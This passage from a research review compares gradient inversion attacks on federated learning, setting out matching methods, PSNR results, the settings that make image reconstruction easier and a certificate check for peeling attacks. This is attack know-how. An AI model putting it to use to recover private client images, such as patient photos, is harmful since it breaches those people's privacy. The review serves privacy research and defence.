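1. Match the direction of the gradient with the cosine distance, giving extra weight to the entries where the client's gradient is not zero.
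2. Keep the direction fixed with the same distance and add a term for the size of each entry, scaled so that a few large entries do not dominate.

For single images and an untrained ResNet-18, this raised PSNR from 25.50 dB for the best earlier attack to 47.74 dB on CIFAR-10, and from 15.58 dB to 20.46 dB on ImageNet. In the ablation on photographs of faces, matching again helped more than the prior. The second stage added 5.9 dB, while rescaling the TV penalty added 1.5 dB.

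Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage disappears with larger batches. On batches of 16 faces, their attack averaged 13.21 dB, slightly below the best earlier attack. They conclude that the risk is highest when a client has little data or computing power, as when training on a phone.

### Comparing the settings

The five studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they attacked different clients.

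| Study | Priors in the matching attacks | Images per step | Local steps | Client's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | TV, estimated normalisation statistics | 1 in most tests | 1 | Modern classifiers and detectors, mostly in training mode |
| Du and colleagues | TV, BN statistics or a GAN | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 | ResNet-18 and other classifiers, early and late in training |
| Guo and colleagues | TV | 1 to 64 | Up to 5 epochs | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, untrained and trained |
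| *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* | TV, few active features | 16 to 64 | 1 to 12 | Mostly a pretrained ResNet-10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | TV | 1 to 32 | 1 to 8 | Mostly an untrained ResNet-18 |

FedLeak's results look like the strongest evidence against the sceptics, but they depend heavily on the setup. Zhu and colleagues examined its released code and found that it replaces the network's ReLU activations with sigmoid, which Guo and colleagues' tests of CI-Net had already linked to easier attacks. The code also passes its guesses through a generator network and enlarges the half-size output. Jeon and colleagues' tests of GIAS showed that even an untrained generator favours natural-looking images, so FedLeak contains a prior that its formula does not include.

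Zhu and colleagues then ran FedLeak on ReLU networks in inference mode. It averaged 12.35 dB for batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, whereas *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* reports 23.06 dB for the same dataset and batch size. The networks differ in depth, and Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the code to their test framework, which may have reduced the quality of its reconstructions. When they ran the original code unchanged, FedLeak outperformed their own attack. Even so, the gap of about 11 dB is too large to apply the published figures to an ordinary ReLU network without a new test.

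Zhu and colleagues' headline results also come from a favourable setting, with one image and a ResNet-18 in inference mode. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, their attack averaged only 10.93 dB. Valadi and colleagues did better with batches of that size, recovering recognisable images from a post-activation ResNet-18 in inference mode, and from a pre-activation one in training mode even when they had to estimate the client's statistics. Some of the difference may arise because they chose vulnerable images and judged the results partly by eye, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen images. Zhu and colleagues also tested several local steps, but the client took them all on one small batch with a learning rate of 0.0001, which hardly changes the model. A real epoch goes through different images, as FedLeak's 12-step test does.

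The studies conflict more directly about trained models. Du and colleagues' attacks failed after the early rounds, but Zhu and colleagues still recovered CIFAR-10 images from a network with 95% accuracy. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues attacked images the model had not seen, to represent a client who has just joined. A model usually makes larger errors on new images, which produce larger gradients, so a client who joins late is not necessarily safe.

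Studies also disagree on how network depth affects reconstruction. Guo and colleagues got worse results from a ResNet-50 with one image than from a ResNet-18 with 64, while FedLeak did 1.2 to 1.9 dB better on a ResNet-34 than on a ResNet-10. One explanation is that extra layers add equations but make the search harder, so the outcome depends on how good the optimiser is.

Their findings on compression are compatible. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* found that heavy rounding stopped FedLeak but reduced the model's accuracy to about 10%, worse than random guessing among the five tissue classes. It tested 4 bits and 1 bit, but not the 2 bits that Du and colleagues recommend. Such defences may be rare in practice, since a review of 89 medical applications, cited in the same paper, found that only six used differential privacy.

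### Certifying a reconstruction

Unlike researchers, a real attacker cannot compare a reconstruction with the original, and neither can a regulator who wants to know whether a reconstructed image shows an actual patient. *No More Guessing* (2026) addresses this problem with an attack whose results the server can verify.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show how such a check can work when the first layer is fully connected. Their peeling attack gets one candidate image from each neuron, but some candidates mix several images. Subtracting a mixture from the gradient would corrupt every later recovery.

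To test a candidate, the server runs it through the model and predicts the bias gradient that it should have caused. Let $J_n$ be the rate at which the logit for class $n$ changes with the neuron's output. For a batch of $B$ images, the candidate's share of the bias gradient is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_n J_n\,p_n - J_\ell\Big),$$

where $p_n$ are the predicted probabilities and $\ell$ is the label under test. Suppose the batch has two images, $J$ is (1, 0, 2) and the model gives the candidate the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The prediction is −0.1 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2 and −0.6 for class 3. If the client's gradient shows 0.4, the candidate passes and its label is class 2. If it shows 0.25, no label fits and the server rejects the candidate. One neuron could agree by chance, so the check uses all the neurons that produced the same candidate.

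The certificate shows whether a reconstructed image is genuine, however noisy or clean it looks. Gradient matching on a convolutional network provides no such certificate, because a good match does not rule out other images that match equally well.
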